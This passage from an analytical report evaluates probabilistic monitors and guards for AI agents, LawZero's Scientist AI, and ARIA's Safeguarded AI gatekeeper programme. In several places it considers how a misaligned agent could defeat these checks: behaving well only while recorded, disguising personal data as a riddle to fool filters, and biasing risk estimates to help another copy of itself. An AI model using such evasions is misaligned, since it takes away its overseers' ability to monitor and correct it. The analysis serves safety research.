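A theorem gives the number of recorded runs ProbGuard needs for its estimate of the chance of staying safe to be within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee, which covers only the particular probability that the monitor checks. The experiments used 30 runs, fewer than either guarantee requires.

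So the guarantee did not apply to the monitors that produced these results. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. It was, but the evidence for this is an ordinary test result. Even a certified monitor could be wrong by 0.1, which is far too much for a guardrail against catastrophes.

The theorem also covers only errors from having too few runs. Wang and Wei state that it doesn't cover errors from a badly chosen set of facts. Suppose one kitchen in ten has a gas leak, but the facts don't include gas. ProbGuard would treat leaking and normal kitchens as the same state, and more runs would only give a more precise average of the two. This is the same problem as the bypass pipe that no hypothesis included.

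Such a chain may also be unreliable for a misaligned agent, because its probabilities describe how the agent behaved while the developers were recording it, and ProbGuard doesn't update them afterwards. If the agent behaved well during recording and differently later, the chain would no longer describe it. In the household test, GPT-4o-mini both produced the recorded runs and performed the tasks, so the results don't show whether the estimates would stay accurate if the agent changed.

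### Other guards for language-model agents

Little comparable evidence exists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one study in its collection, ProbGuard, that addresses probabilistic safety. Outside that collection, it also mentions AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Learning during operation might help with an agent that changes over time, although AgentGuard could still detect a change only after seeing some of the new behaviour.

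*ShieldAgent* (2025) starts from written policies instead of recorded behaviour. It extracts the proposed action from the agent's output, looks up the rules about that kind of action, and combines them in a probabilistic model. Each rule has a learned weight that reflects its importance to the decision. The resulting probability combines rules that depend on one another, but doesn't estimate how often the action would cause harm. Wang and Wei criticise this kind of guard for reacting only when an action breaks a rule or is about to, when it may be too late to prevent an accident.

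*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of correlated mistakes in the detectors that many security rules depend on. For example, a company might forbid an agent to email personal data and run two filters over every message, each of which misses personal data 1% of the time. If the filters' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same data 0.01% of the time, but if they always made the same mistakes, both would miss it 1% of the time. The paper's method calculates an upper limit on the failure rate that holds whatever the correlations are, so in this example it would have to allow for the 1%.

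The method reportedly gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier ones on standard benchmarks for rule violations by agents that use a command line or other software tools. The limit improves on assuming independence, but someone still has to supply the 1% miss rate. An agent that deliberately disguised the data, for example by writing a phone number as a riddle, could raise the miss rate far above 1%, and the calculation would then use the wrong number.

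### LawZero has proposed experiments

Scientist AI is the design that addresses misalignment most directly. When LawZero announced its formal safety case in July 2026, it described experiments that could test the case's assumptions but reported no results from them. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether contextualised data makes a network more honest or how well a trained Predictor estimates harm.

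In the announcement, Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, nevertheless calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. According to the announcement, there is also no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. These claims follow from the mathematical argument only if its assumptions hold for real networks, which the experiments are meant to test.

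The exploding bandit experiment measured explosions and reward, but it used exact posteriors instead of a trained network. The GFlowNet experiments measured how accurately trained networks sampled or solved problems. Neither tested whether a network trained to explain human statements would give true answers when those statements were misleading.

A basic test of contextualisation would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same documents, one with contextualisation and one without, and compare their answers where popular claims conflict with measurements. This would test prediction accuracy, but to learn about deception they would also need cases where a wrong answer would serve a network's hidden goal, such as when it estimates the risk of an action that helps another copy of itself.

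### Britain's plan for a gatekeeper

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to apply guaranteed safe AI to the most capable systems. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, had a budget of £59 million and began work in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

ARIA originally planned to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it to design narrower AI systems for particular jobs, such as running part of an energy network. Only systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety for their intended use would leave the facility. ARIA called this arrangement a *gatekeeper* and hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

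The programme had three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding** would provide the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs.
- **Machine learning** would adapt frontier AI to use them.
- **Applications** would try out the resulting systems in fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a single £18 million award to carry out the main phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA thought the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it set unusual conditions for a research grant. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with strong protection against theft of its AI models and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. For-profit companies and universities couldn't host the work, but they could set up a separate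 non-profit to do it. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources.

ARIA stopped the selection around the application deadline of 1 October 2025 and never made the award. Dalrymple explained the decision on 28 November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements confirmed this. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop, and that the programme would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

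If ordinary frontier models can write good world models and proofs, a gatekeeper should be cheaper to build, so this reason doesn't count against the gatekeeper itself. ARIA's other reasons weaken the original plan more. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Agreement matters because a gatekeeper only protects people from the AI systems behind it. If one company keeps its model in a secure facility and another sells access to an equally capable one, the first company's guarantee doesn't cover the second company's model.

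ARIA gives a similar reason on its *Safeguarded AI* page for dropping the next round of applications, which would have covered physical systems controlled by software. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified. Projects from the first round continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. This work may lead to a useful product, but it doesn't test whether a gatekeeper can contain a misaligned AI.

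Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. ARIA moved the £18 million to the first technical area, which it renamed Tooling. It cancelled the machine-learning area, so Applications became the second area, with an initial focus on cybersecurity.

### What survived of the plan

Much of the original mathematics is still part of the programme. ARIA wants to build an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. The language for these models should handle continuous and step-by-step processes, Bayesian probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. A specification could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, much like the second limit in the safety argument for Scientist AI.

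The purpose has changed more than the mathematics. The first plan was meant to control what powerful AI could do, while the new one is mainly meant to make society harder to damage, by using AI to produce software that attackers can't easily break. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. These connections increasingly run over the public internet instead of dedicated wires.

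There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attacks. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, engineers installed verified components on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attacks by testers. The work took much human effort, which ARIA hopes AI can reduce. Under the call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams build verified components in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then tries to break them. These tests will check whether attackers can make the software violate its security rules.

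A verified firewall would work as well against a misaligned AI agent as against a human attacker, because its proof doesn't depend on who sends the messages. But it only protects connections that pass through it, and it can't stop an agent from misusing the access it has been given, so a company's own agent could still delete a database from inside the firewall.

Nobody completed ARIA's gatekeeper or tried it on frontier AI, so the programme provides no evidence about whether its guarantees would have held. Even on the original timetable, the first products or pilots were not due until the end of 2027. But the change of course shows that the plan depended on other developers agreeing to keep their systems behind a gatekeeper, and on the most capable systems advancing slowly enough for the work to finish.

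The new programme may also depend more on alignment than the old one did. Ammann writes that AI agents should be able to help with formal proofs without anyone trusting them blindly, but that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She leaves open whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable" until 2030. A proof checker will reject a misaligned agent's invalid proofs, but it can't detect that a specification is wrong. If agents also help write the specifications, people have to find the errors themselves, in documents that AI may produce much faster than they can read.
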